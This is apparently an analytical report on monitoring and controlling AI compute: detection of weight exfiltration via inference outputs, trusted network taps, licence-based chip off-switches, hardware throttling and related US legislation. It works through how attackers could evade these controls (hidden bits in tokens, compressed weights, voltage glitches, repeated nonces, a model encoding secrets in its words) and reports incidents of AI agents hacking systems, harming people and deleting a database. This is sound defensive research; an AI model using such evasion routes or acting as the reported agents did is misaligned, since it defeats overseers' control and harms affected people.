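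If the check limits hidden data to 0.5 per cent of the output, stealing a model takes 200 times as long. Suppose 1,000 GB of text leaves the data centre each day and a hacker could use all of it if there were no check. Stealing a 1 TB model would then take about a day without the check and over 200 days with it. However, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, which would cut the 200 days to between 2 and 13.

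The false alarm rate is the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags as dangerous. The paper's abstract gives it as below 1 per cent, and the introduction gives it as 0.01 per cent. The results show it only in a graph, which Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) read as 0.01 per cent in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. At 4 bytes per token, 1,000 GB a day is 250 billion tokens, so checking all of them would produce about 25 million false alarms a day at the 0.01 per cent rate.

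### When to raise the alarm

A verifier therefore has to combine many weak signals without eventually accusing an honest server just because it has watched for long enough. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) does this with a method that works like betting.

The verifier starts with 1 point and bets, before each answer, that the answer will contain a mismatch too wide for rounding to explain easily. Honest answers sometimes contain one too, so the verifier first measures how often this happens while it still trusts the server. If the rate is at most 10 per cent, the verifier might multiply its points by 2.8 after an answer with a wide mismatch and by 0.8 after any other. With an honest server, the average multiplier is then at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the points don't grow on average. Probability theory then limits the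 chance that an honest server ever brings the verifier to 200 points to at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts.

If tampering raises the rate to 50 per cent, two answers typically multiply the points by 2.8 × 0.8 = 2.24, and the total passes 200 after about 13 answers. The real method averages seven such bets, each with its own definition of a wide mismatch, and adjusts the stakes as it goes. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, including the risk that the initial measurement was inaccurate.

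In tests on four models, attackers who did not know the seed set off the alarm every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and honest servers never set it off. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch because they could tell which mismatches would pass as normal. On Qwen3-32B, the method caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which produces more wide mismatches even without tampering, it missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token for all 250 answers of the test. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens, so the method is much better at protecting a terabyte of weights than a small secret.

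Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried raising the alarm at the first token classified as dangerous under Rinberg and colleagues' rules. This policy flagged the honest server in at least 98 per cent of runs and missed every attacker without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues did not specify when to raise the alarm, so the result is evidence against this simple policy, not against their limit on capacity.

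The 1 per cent guarantee holds only if the server was honest during the initial measurement and later prompts resemble the ones used in it. An attacker who can send prompts might deliberately break the second condition.

### The same leak from a larger cluster

Cankaya and colleagues apply the Qwen3-30B-A3B result to a very large data centre. They round 0.5 per cent of 17 bits to 0.1 bits per token and assume 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

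0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits per second

A 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits, so an attacker would need 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days, to smuggle it out. This is a worst case, in which the data centre is completely busy and the attacker controls every answer.

The 2.3 days is much shorter than the 200 days above because the larger data centre sends 138 times as much text. At 4 bytes, or 32 bits, per token, 0.1 bits per token is about 0.3 per cent of that text.

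| | Rinberg and colleagues | Cankaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent per day | 1,000 GB | 138,000 GB |
| Share that can leak | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Leak per day | 5 GB | 430 GB |
| Time to steal 1 TB | 200 days | 2.3 days |

The 0.1-bit figure is derived from the 0.5 per cent figure, so the agreement between the two results doesn't confirm either. Even at the 0.030 bits per token that went unnoticed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1 TB could leave the larger data centre in about eight days. The check limits leaks as a share of the text produced, so it gives less protection when a data centre produces more text.

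### Closing the gap with exact replay

A server can still hide some data because the verifier allows small rounding differences. With deterministic inference, or with the detailed records that Cankaya calls for, the verifier can require an exact match, so a single wrong token is enough to expose the server.

If each wrong token carries 17 bits, a thief would need about 470 billion of them to move 1 TB, which is nearly a billion answers of 500 tokens. If these answers made up 1 per cent of the traffic, 460 random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. But an encryption key needs only 16 wrong tokens, which could all be in one answer that the verifier never checks.

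Exact replay is practical even without GPUs. Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 requests a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take the raw computing power of about three server processors. Imitating a GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as much. The software doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include most of the leading models. Cankaya found nothing in the design of these models that should prevent the software from supporting them.

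### Network taps that neither side has to trust

All these checks need honest records. A company that fears hackers can keep its own, but a government that wants to check another country's data centre can't rely on the operator's. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for this situation, which sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. For outgoing data, it works as follows:

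1. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that the operator could otherwise choose freely, using random numbers where necessary.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals little.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which replays it without showing it to the verifier.

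In the proposed design for such a device, only one side has to trust each processor, and the other side can check its output. The more obvious design uses one processor that both sides trust, but hidden changes to a chip during manufacture are so hard to rule out that neither side could be sure of that processor.

The checking relies on passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide a beam of light in two. When the verifier's processor sends a hash, a splitter gives the operator a copy. The operator calculates the hash independently and compares the two, so it would notice if the processor sent customers' data instead. The operator also controls when each hash leaves, to stop the processor from signalling through timing. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the operator hasn't changed anything. A splitter has no software to hack, and optical isolators, which let light through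 in only one direction, keep either side from interfering with the other's copy.

The random numbers in step 1 must not come from one side alone, since that side could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a secret number. They then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits are equal and 1 where they differ. If either side picked its number at random, the result is random too.

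The design still assumes that nobody can find different data with the same hash and that the data centre has no other way to communicate. The second assumption is strong, because radio signals, power lines and even heat could carry messages past the device. The taps also don't show what the chips compute, so an operator could run a forbidden calculation inside but would struggle to get a large result out.

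Nobody has built the complete device, though its main parts exist. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, they estimate that the operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. Some covert channels would remain. For example, an operator could fake a hardware failure in the middle of an answer, but this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, compared with 40 million bits a second through the text itself.

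### Output that the model was meant to produce

Replay verification catches a server that alters the model's output. In a footnote, Rinberg and colleagues point out that replay offers no defence if the model's intended behaviour is to reveal the weights. The replay would reveal the same data, so every token would match.

The same applies if the model itself is the attacker. The limit of 0.1 bits per token covers only departures from the model's own choices, so a model that chooses its words to pass on a secret can send far more. Most models can't read their own weights, but an agent may well see passwords or private files during its work. Exact replay doesn't help here, because it would reproduce the same message.

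A cap on total outgoing data, which Rinberg and colleagues say Anthropic uses, does apply to such a model, because the cap counts bytes regardless of how the words were chosen. It can slow the theft of a terabyte of weights, but a password is small enough to fit under any practical cap.

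## An off-switch built into the chip

A cap on outgoing data has no effect on a calculation that stays inside the data centre. Stopping the calculation means stopping the chips. A cooperative operator can cut the power, but that doesn't help with chips stolen, smuggled abroad or hidden from inspectors. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie proposes chips that halt by themselves when licences stop arriving. His design, which has no prototype, puts thousands of small circuits called security blocks in every AI chip, and each block needs its own licence.

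### Two earlier versions

Chip licensing grew out of export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a smuggled chip works as well as a legal one. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a security module on each chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) was up to date and that the chip had an operating licence where the rules required one. If either check failed, the chip would not run.

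Later that year, Petrie worked out a version for chips already on sale. A firmware update would add the licence check, and he thought adding it could take less than a year on chips with three fairly common features. The chip must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, block a return to older versions, and have protected memory for recording used licences. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 had all three.

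In the firmware version, a single check decides whether the whole chip runs, so an attacker who disturbs that check at the right moment unlocks the whole chip. The 2025 design spreads the decision across the chip but requires new silicon.

### Following one block

Each security block controls a small job that the chip cannot do without. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. The block keeps a count of how many more packets it may send, called its usage allowance. With small numbers for illustration, its day might look like this:

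| Event | Allowance afterwards |
|---|---|
| The chip powers on | 0 |
| The block sends out a nonce | 0 |
| A valid licence for 1,000 operations comes back | 1,000 |
| The block routes 400 packets | 600 |
| The block sends a new nonce and gets another licence for 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Someone submits the same licence again | 1,600 |
| The block routes 1,600 packets | 0, and the switch stops |

Each block checks its licences the same way chip 42 did. A small processor elsewhere on the chip can collect the nonces and distribute the licences. It doesn't need much protection, because an attacker who takes it over can withhold licences but can't create them.

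The block counts operations instead of hours, so an attacker gains nothing by tampering with a clock. The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip that is unplugged and stolen won't work until it receives new licences.

A dead-man's switch works on hidden chips that no "off" signal can reach, but it is slow. The authoriser, who signs the licences, cannot revoke a licence already granted and can only refuse the next one. Petrie's calculations assume two licences a day, and each may stay valid for days. This delay hardly matters for a stolen chip, but if an AI system is already doing damage, someone will still have to cut the power.

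### Why use thousands of blocks

Computer security normally favours the attacker, who needs to find only one hole while the defender has to close them all. Petrie argues that chip locking can reverse this. If the blocks control functions all over the chip, unlocking one achieves very little, so the attacker has to get past most or all of them without damaging the ordinary circuits next to them.

Suppose an attacker can trick a block into accepting a false licence by firing a laser at it, with each shot taking a second and one in 100 working. Tricking one block then takes 100 seconds on average, but tricking 1,000 blocks one after another takes about 28 hours. If a licence lasts half a day, the first blocks will have stopped again long before the attacker reaches the last one.

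The protection is weaker against an attack that hits every block at once, such as a brief drop in the chip's voltage. If each block again has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the first drop unlocks about 10 blocks out of 1,000, and the attacker can keep trying. About 70 drops unlock half the blocks. About 700 unlock nearly all of them, which takes about 12 minutes at one drop a second.

Petrie suggests that blocks check their signatures at random moments, so that one voltage drop affects few of them, and contain detectors that reset the allowance when the voltage is abnormal. The detectors are probably more important than the number of blocks, because a reset undoes the progress from earlier drops. The attacker would then have to unlock nearly all the blocks with one drop.

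An attacker could also rewire the chip with a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and adds microscopic connections. Most of these machines can't accurately edit wires and transistors as small as those on the latest AI chips, and each chip would need thousands of edits. Petrie would also place the security transistors right beside the essential ones, so that a slip of the beam would break the chip.

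Software might bypass the blocks by using only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Manufacturers already sell chips with faulty cores switched off, so a chip can do useful work without all its parts. Someone therefore has to audit the layout to confirm that every route through the chip passes several blocks. Even then, an attacker willing to use only half the chip may need to unlock only half the blocks.

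Having 10,000 copies of a block doesn't protect against a mistake in its design, because every copy has the same fault. It also offers little protection against sabotage at the factory. To detect sabotage, Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. His aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If a factory had altered 10,000 chips out of a million, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but it would almost certainly miss them all if only 100 had been altered.

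### What the blocks cost

Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, and engineers have built one with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that comes to 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. A circuit this small is slow, but it only has to check a signature a couple of times a day.

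The transistors cost little, but the blocks complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty block can stop the chip of a customer who has done nothing wrong. If one block in a million failed during a chip's lifetime, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have a 1 per cent chance of losing one. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this risk as they do for other ready-made circuits in a chip. New chips also take years to design and build, and years more to replace the old ones, which would keep working without a licence.

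### The chance of a repeated nonce

If a block ever generated an old nonce again, the old licence for that nonce would work again too. To estimate the risk, Petrie counts the licences that a large fleet of chips would use in five years:

1,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licences a day × 365 days × 5 years = 3.65 trillion

The paper gives the result as 36 trillion, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip but is ten times too high for 1,000. A 128-bit nonce has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 10^-26. The paper's figure of 10^-25 overstates the risk.

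An attacker who had collected every old licence and made all one billion blocks produce a new nonce every second for five years would have about a one in 600 million chance of a single match. That match would unlock one block for half a day.

All this assumes that the nonces are random. Each comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose tiny timing variations supply random bits. If an attacker disturbed these oscillators until only 20 of the 128 bits varied, there would be only about a million possible nonces. An owner of 1,000 chips would receive a million licences in each round and, after three rounds, would hold a licence for about 94 per cent of the possible nonces. The owner could then stop requesting licences. Petrie would combine bits from several sources, so that an attacker has to disturb all of them. An authoriser who compared incoming nonces would also notice the repeats.

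A thief could also use the nonces to smuggle out data, because encrypted data looks like random noise. A thousand 16-byte nonces come to 16 kilobytes per chip, compared with Petrie's rough figure of 10. A data centre with 100,000 chips would send out 3.2 GB a day, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in about ten months. The thief would lose computing time, since a licence for a fake nonce doesn't unlock anything. Still, Petrie acknowledges that the traffic may worry operators, especially those who keep their data centres off the internet.

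### Blocks that work differently

Petrie would mix several types of block in one chip, so that a flaw in one type does not unlock the others. Some could use different signature schemes, in case the main scheme fails. Others could work without one of the design's main elements.

One variant has no random number generator. Its nonce is the block's number followed by a count of the licences the block has used. The count is stored in antifuses, microscopic links that a high voltage closes permanently, and 2,000 of them are enough for daily licences over five years. The authoriser knows in advance what the next nonce should be, so the nonce can't carry hidden data. However, the high voltage comes from outside the block. If an attacker disables its source, the count may stop rising, and a used licence could work again.

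Another variant replaces public-key signatures with a secret that the block and the authoriser share. The authoriser encrypts the nonce with this 256-bit secret using a standard cipher, AES-256, and the block does the same and compares the results. Quantum computers are a much smaller threat to this cipher than to today's signatures. But the chip now has to store a secret, which an attacker could steal. Petrie would give every block its own secret, so that an attacker who reads one under a microscope can unlock only that block. The authoriser needs a copy of every secret, which takes just 32 GB for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and anyone who copied this file could license all of those blocks.

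The paper lists the area of the AES circuit as 20 square micrometres in an older, 40-nanometre process. That can't be right, because only a few dozen gates fit in that area and even the smallest AES circuits need over 2,000. The conclusion that these blocks would fit is probably still right, since a well-protected AES circuit needs thousands of gates, about as many as the signature checker.

The last variant, the circuit with 10,000 secret bits, uses no cryptography. Each licence consists of 50 of those bits. Petrie estimates that forging a licence takes about a year (2^25 guesses at one a second), allowing for roughly 100 monthly licences over five years, no two of which share a bit.

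That is the worst case, because randomly chosen bits overlap between licences. Each licence leaves a given bit unused with a probability of 99.5 per cent, so after 100 licences about 61 per cent of the bits (0.995^100) are still secret. The next licence contains about 30 unknown bits instead of 25, and trying every combination takes 34 years. The faster attack, in which the block issues a fresh nonce for every guess, takes about two years instead of about three weeks.

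The difference matters because a correct guess allows only a month of use. An attacker who needed three weeks per guess could keep most of these blocks running, but one who needed two years could keep only about 4 per cent running at a time.

### Nvidia's objection

The plan would matter only if Nvidia built the blocks into its chips, and Nvidia opposes the whole idea. In August 2025 it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia's main technical argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Its chips are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and a hacker who gained control of the switch could turn them off.

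Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government kept a way to recover the keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data that gave the government access, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. The project failed soon afterwards.

One reply to Nvidia is that a licence has a much more limited purpose than the Clipper chip, which let the government read private messages. A security block holds no key to anyone's data and can only stop working. It also isn't secret, since the owner has to pass on the nonces. Petrie also requires that nobody be able to use the blocks to steal data or alter calculations, although customers would need independent audits of the design and the factory to believe this requirement had been met. A law could limit the blocks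 to large data-centre chips and exempt hospital scanners.

Another reply is that no single person or agency needs to control the switch. Petrie would split control of the signing keys between independent parties and use different keys for different batches of chips. The Clipper project also split each key, giving half to each of two agencies. This did not reassure people who distrusted the government, because both agencies belonged to it.

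Nvidia is partly right about the single point of failure. Thousands of blocks make a chip hard to unlock, but an attacker who only wants to disable it still needs just one weakness, such as a fault in one essential type of block or a way to destroy the signing keys. Mixing different designs helps against thieves but gives a saboteur more designs to choose from. This risk is serious if a country's hospitals and banks run on licensed chips, but modest if the chips only train large models.

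### Who holds the keys

Petrie leaves the question of who should authorise chips outside his paper, beyond suggesting domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. His answer to theft is a quorum, in which several parties must sign before a licence is valid. The number of signatures required determines which kind of abuse is easier. Suppose there are five key holders and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each one, independently of the others:

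| Signatures needed | Chance the attacker can issue licences | Chance the attacker can block all licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If all five key holders must sign, forging a licence is very hard, but any one of them can shut down every chip by not signing. Requiring three of the five is a reasonable compromise, and more than ten times as safe as a single key holder against both forgery and shutdown. Those figures assume the holders are independent, which five agencies under one president would not be.

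Backing up the keys involves a similar trade-off. Petrie recommends storing encrypted copies in several places in case someone tries to destroy the keys, but each extra copy also has to be protected from theft.

None of this helps if the rightful key holders misuse their power. A government could withhold licences from an ally during a trade dispute, or from a company that had criticised it. The chip can verify a regulator's signature on a licence, but it cannot check whether a refusal was justified. A public record of requests and refusals would at least make such pressure visible. Foreign buyers would probably also want a say in the quorum, and without one they would have good reason to buy chips elsewhere.

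Shutdown orders can also affect more people than intended. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. This required no special chip. An off-switch in the chip would be even less selective, because it stops everything the chip does. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular models or workloads. That would let harmless work continue, but it would also let the key holder decide what people may compute.

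### Where US law stands in late 2026

The closest measures in the United States concern where chips are and what AI companies must be able to do, not circuits that halt a chip.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is about finding smuggled chips and does not call for a kill switch. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from the Act becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to use techniques that were feasible on the day the law took effect, which favours existing tools over a block that needs new silicon. It could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that an owner who knows when the inspectors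 are coming can move the evidence first.

A stricter option is a ping, in which a server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. The server still relies on a secret key inside the chip to confirm which chip replied, and that check fails if someone has copied the key.

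The industry has disagreed about whether chip tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing.

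Supporters have been trying to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the effort to add three export-control measures to the bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which would further restrict China's access to AI chips and could go to a House vote within days (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

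On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make some location checks compulsory. Neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server data and communication delays.

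Martin (2026) explains in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Fleet Intelligence is a free service with open-source code. It maps a customer's chips, monitors their health and checks their integrity with cryptography, but none of these functions stops a chip. In 2025 Nvidia defended software of this kind by contrasting optional features under the user's control with hardware backdoors, but the software will no longer be optional for neoclouds.

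The AI Kill Switch Act covers shutdowns, but its requirements apply to AI companies rather than chips. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, days after the news that an OpenAI model had hacked into Hugging Face. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence.

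A company without a working kill switch would face fines of up to $2 million a day, and a company that ignored an order would face up to $20 million a day. According to Roll Call, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. A company could comply with ordinary software controls, which are quicker than waiting for a licence with days left to expire. Those controls would not help if the model had copied itself to someone else's machines. A licence would not help either if the owner of those machines was still receiving licences in good faith.

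*Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the bill applies to models that cost at least $100 million to train and exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. That exemption could matter a great deal, because the OpenAI model broke out during an internal test of its hacking skills. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

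## Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

An off-switch can only stop a chip or leave it running, but evidence that an AI system is dangerous is rarely clear-cut. If one alarm in 50 is real, an operator who halts the data centre at every alarm will stop harmless work 49 times for each real threat. After enough false alarms, the operator will probably start waiting for stronger evidence, which may come too late.

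In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani, with their Princeton colleagues Malek and Wentzlaff, propose a chip that can slow its AI work by varying amounts. They call a full shutdown "too drastic", partly because not every threat requires one. Guillotine, the design by Mickens and colleagues that treats the model as the attacker, also has graded controls, with six levels ranging from normal running to destroying the machines by fire or flood. Its middle levels restrict what a model can access, whereas the Princeton controls restrict how fast the model runs.

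### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A chip works differently when it reads the prompt than when it writes the answer. In the first phase, called prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, so it can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens. The speed of prefill is usually limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

In the second phase, called decode, the chip must fetch the weights again for every new token. A model with 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 16 GB. If the memory delivers 4.8 TB a second, fetching the weights once takes 3.3 milliseconds, so a single user can't get more than about 300 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Fraunhofer IIS's *Rethinking the Energy Bill of Large Language Model Inference* reports that the computing cores are more than 88 per cent idle in this phase. Serving many users at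 once raises total output, because each fetch then produces a token for every user.

This is why capping a GPU's electrical power, the usual way to slow it, is a poor safety control. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) tested caps between 280 and 700 watts on an Nvidia H200. In most tests the chip drew less than 300 watts while writing answers, and its speed changed by less than 3 per cent. Only large batches with long answers slowed down much, by up to 44 per cent. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that on a newer Nvidia chip, a 400-watt cap had no effect on the speed of a reasoning task, while a 300-watt cap made it 3.1 times slower.

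### Four controls on the memory

A GPU keeps the weights in a large main memory. The cores all share the L2 cache, a smaller and faster store between them and main memory. Each core also has its own small store, called shared memory because the threads running on that core share it.

Ma and Forzani simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, running matrix multiplications of the sizes found in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They tried ten controls, cutting each resource to one eighth or making each delay eight times as long, and selected four:

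| Control | What it does | Speed lost reading the prompt | Speed lost writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | Stops new data from entering most of the cache | 80% | 3% |
| L2 delay | Holds each request before the cache handles it | 3% | 80% |
| L2 response rate | Spaces out the cache's responses | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access | Lets a core use 4 memory banks at once instead of 32 | 63% | 17% |

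Losing 80 per cent of its speed means that a job takes five times as long.

A smaller cache slows prompt reading because the cores keep reusing the same data and have to fetch whatever no longer fits from main memory again. Writing an answer involves little reuse, so cache size hardly matters. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (Pan, An and colleagues, 2026) also found in simulation that this phase is insensitive to lost L2 capacity. A delay mainly slows answer writing, because a core has very little other arithmetic to do while it waits, whereas a core reading a prompt has plenty.

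Slowing a clock can have an even larger effect. Slowing the clock of the network that connects the cores to the cache reduced prompt-reading speed by 87 per cent. The Princeton group left clocks out of its final four choices because slowing them also slows most other programs.

How well each control works depends on how many tokens the chip processes together. The delay works well at 128 tokens and the other three work well at 4,096, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024. If an authority switched on only the delay, the person or model running the server could avoid much of the slowdown by handling more requests at once. A reliable throttle would therefore need at least two of the controls. Their effects usually overlap, so two controls that each halve the chip's speed tend to leave it running at more than a quarter of its full speed.

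### Cost and speed of the controls

The group built the controls from parts that chip designers already use, which keeps them small. By the group's count, the cache-size control adds 5,120 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each), the delay control adds 10,680, the response-rate control adds 10,400 and the shared-memory control adds none. These are tiny additions to a chip with 54 billion transistors.

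The estimate of the hardware needed for the delay looks too low, however. It is based on storing one waiting request in each of the cache's 40 banks, and a request may wait up to 1,600 cycles. If each request must leave before the next can enter, a bank at the longest delay handles only one request every 1,600 cycles, and the chip slows down far more than fivefold. A milder slowdown requires each bank to hold many requests at once, though this would still be a small addition to the chip.

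Each control changes its setting in a single clock cycle, but the chip takes longer to settle at its new speed. After the deepest cut to shared memory, prompt reading settled within about 5,000 cycles, or 3.5 microseconds at the A100's 1.41 GHz. After a cut to cache size, settling took about 80,000 cycles, or 57 microseconds, because old data stays in the closed part of the cache until new data replaces it elsewhere. The paper gives this time as about 50 milliseconds, which is nearly a thousand times too long. The study has no settling time for answer writing because, in the simulator, the delay's effect appears mainly at the end of the run.

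### Which work slows down

The group ran six programs for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing to see whether the controls spare other work. All except a wave simulation, which also depends on shared memory, lost much less speed than the language models, but switching off whole cores slowed nearly everything.

The test shows that the controls can separate AI from graphics, but not that they can separate dangerous AI from harmless AI. There is little reason to expect that they can, since both do the same kind of arithmetic. None of the six programs tested was a language model. In a data centre that only serves language models, an 80 per cent throttle loses four fifths as much output as a shutdown.

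Throttling still has some advantages there. An operator can begin with a 20 per cent cut, and jobs that turn out to be harmless can speed up again without starting over. The shared-memory control can also act on individual cores, which might let an operator slow one customer's work without slowing the rest.

### How far to trust the simulation

Nobody has built a chip with these controls, and every slowdown above comes from a simulator called Accel-Sim. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, goes a step further for the shared-memory control and gives the kind of circuit description that engineers use to make real chips.

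*Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) compared Accel-Sim with four real GPUs of the A100's generation and found average errors in running time of 28 to 32 per cent, with a worst case of 543 per cent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*, measured an average error of 32.5 per cent for a later version of Accel-Sim on the A800, a close relative of the A100. They traced much of the simulator's error on memory-heavy programs to its simplified model of the memory, the part of the chip that the Princeton controls act on.

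These errors are for chips running at full speed. The error for a throttled chip could be larger or smaller, and nobody can measure it until someone builds one. The difference between losing 80 per cent and losing 3 per cent is probably too big to be an artefact, and there are good physical reasons for it, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

Ma and Forzani expect the same trends on newer GPUs, since these also depend on their memory. That is plausible, but they can't confirm it with their simulator. When Pan and colleagues scaled an older version of Accel-Sim up to an H100, the next generation after the A100, it was off by 46 per cent on matrix multiplications from the same software library that Ma and Forzani used. Their updated version has an average error of 13.5 per cent on the H100, so someone could now repeat the experiment with a better tool. Some AI chips, such as those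 from Cerebras, keep tens of gigabytes of fast memory on the chip itself and would need separate controls.

### Getting the order to the chip

The Princeton design works only if nobody can alter its circuits and no software can reach its controls. Both assumptions are reasonable when the threat is a model acting alone. The model could rewrite its own programs to suit slower memory, but Ma and Forzani argue that it would gain little, because the programs they tested already adapt to the hardware. The assumption about the circuits is much weaker if a person has the chip in a laboratory.

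The order to slow down could come from a detector on the chip, which would require better methods for interpreting what a model is doing, or from an outside authority whose signature the chip checks, as it would for a licence. The signature stops an attacker from forging an order to speed up again, but the attacker could still block the order to slow down. Licences avoid this problem, and slowing could be combined with them, so that a chip slows down when its licence expires and stops only if no new one arrives for some time.

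### Detecting the danger in time

The study does not cover how to detect a problem, which is likely to account for most of the delay. A throttle that takes effect in 57 microseconds helps little if people need a day to notice the problem.

On 28 July 2026, during a test of AI agents' hacking skills, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The transfers resulted from the misbehaviour, so a throttle triggered by them could only have limited further harm.

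Some harm happens too fast for anyone to react. In April 2026 a coding agent misunderstood a routine task and deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all the backups, in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Even if a throttle had stretched the nine seconds to 45, probably no one would have stepped in. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent did the damage with a single command to another company's service. A throttle might therefore not have added much time, because the speed of the agent's own chip no longer mattered once it had sent the command.

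### Whether slower is safer

Ma and Forzani argue that a throttled AI must either take longer over the same work or switch to a weaker model, and that both reduce the risk. Taking longer reduces it only if someone uses the extra time, since instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous if they take five minutes to write instead of one.

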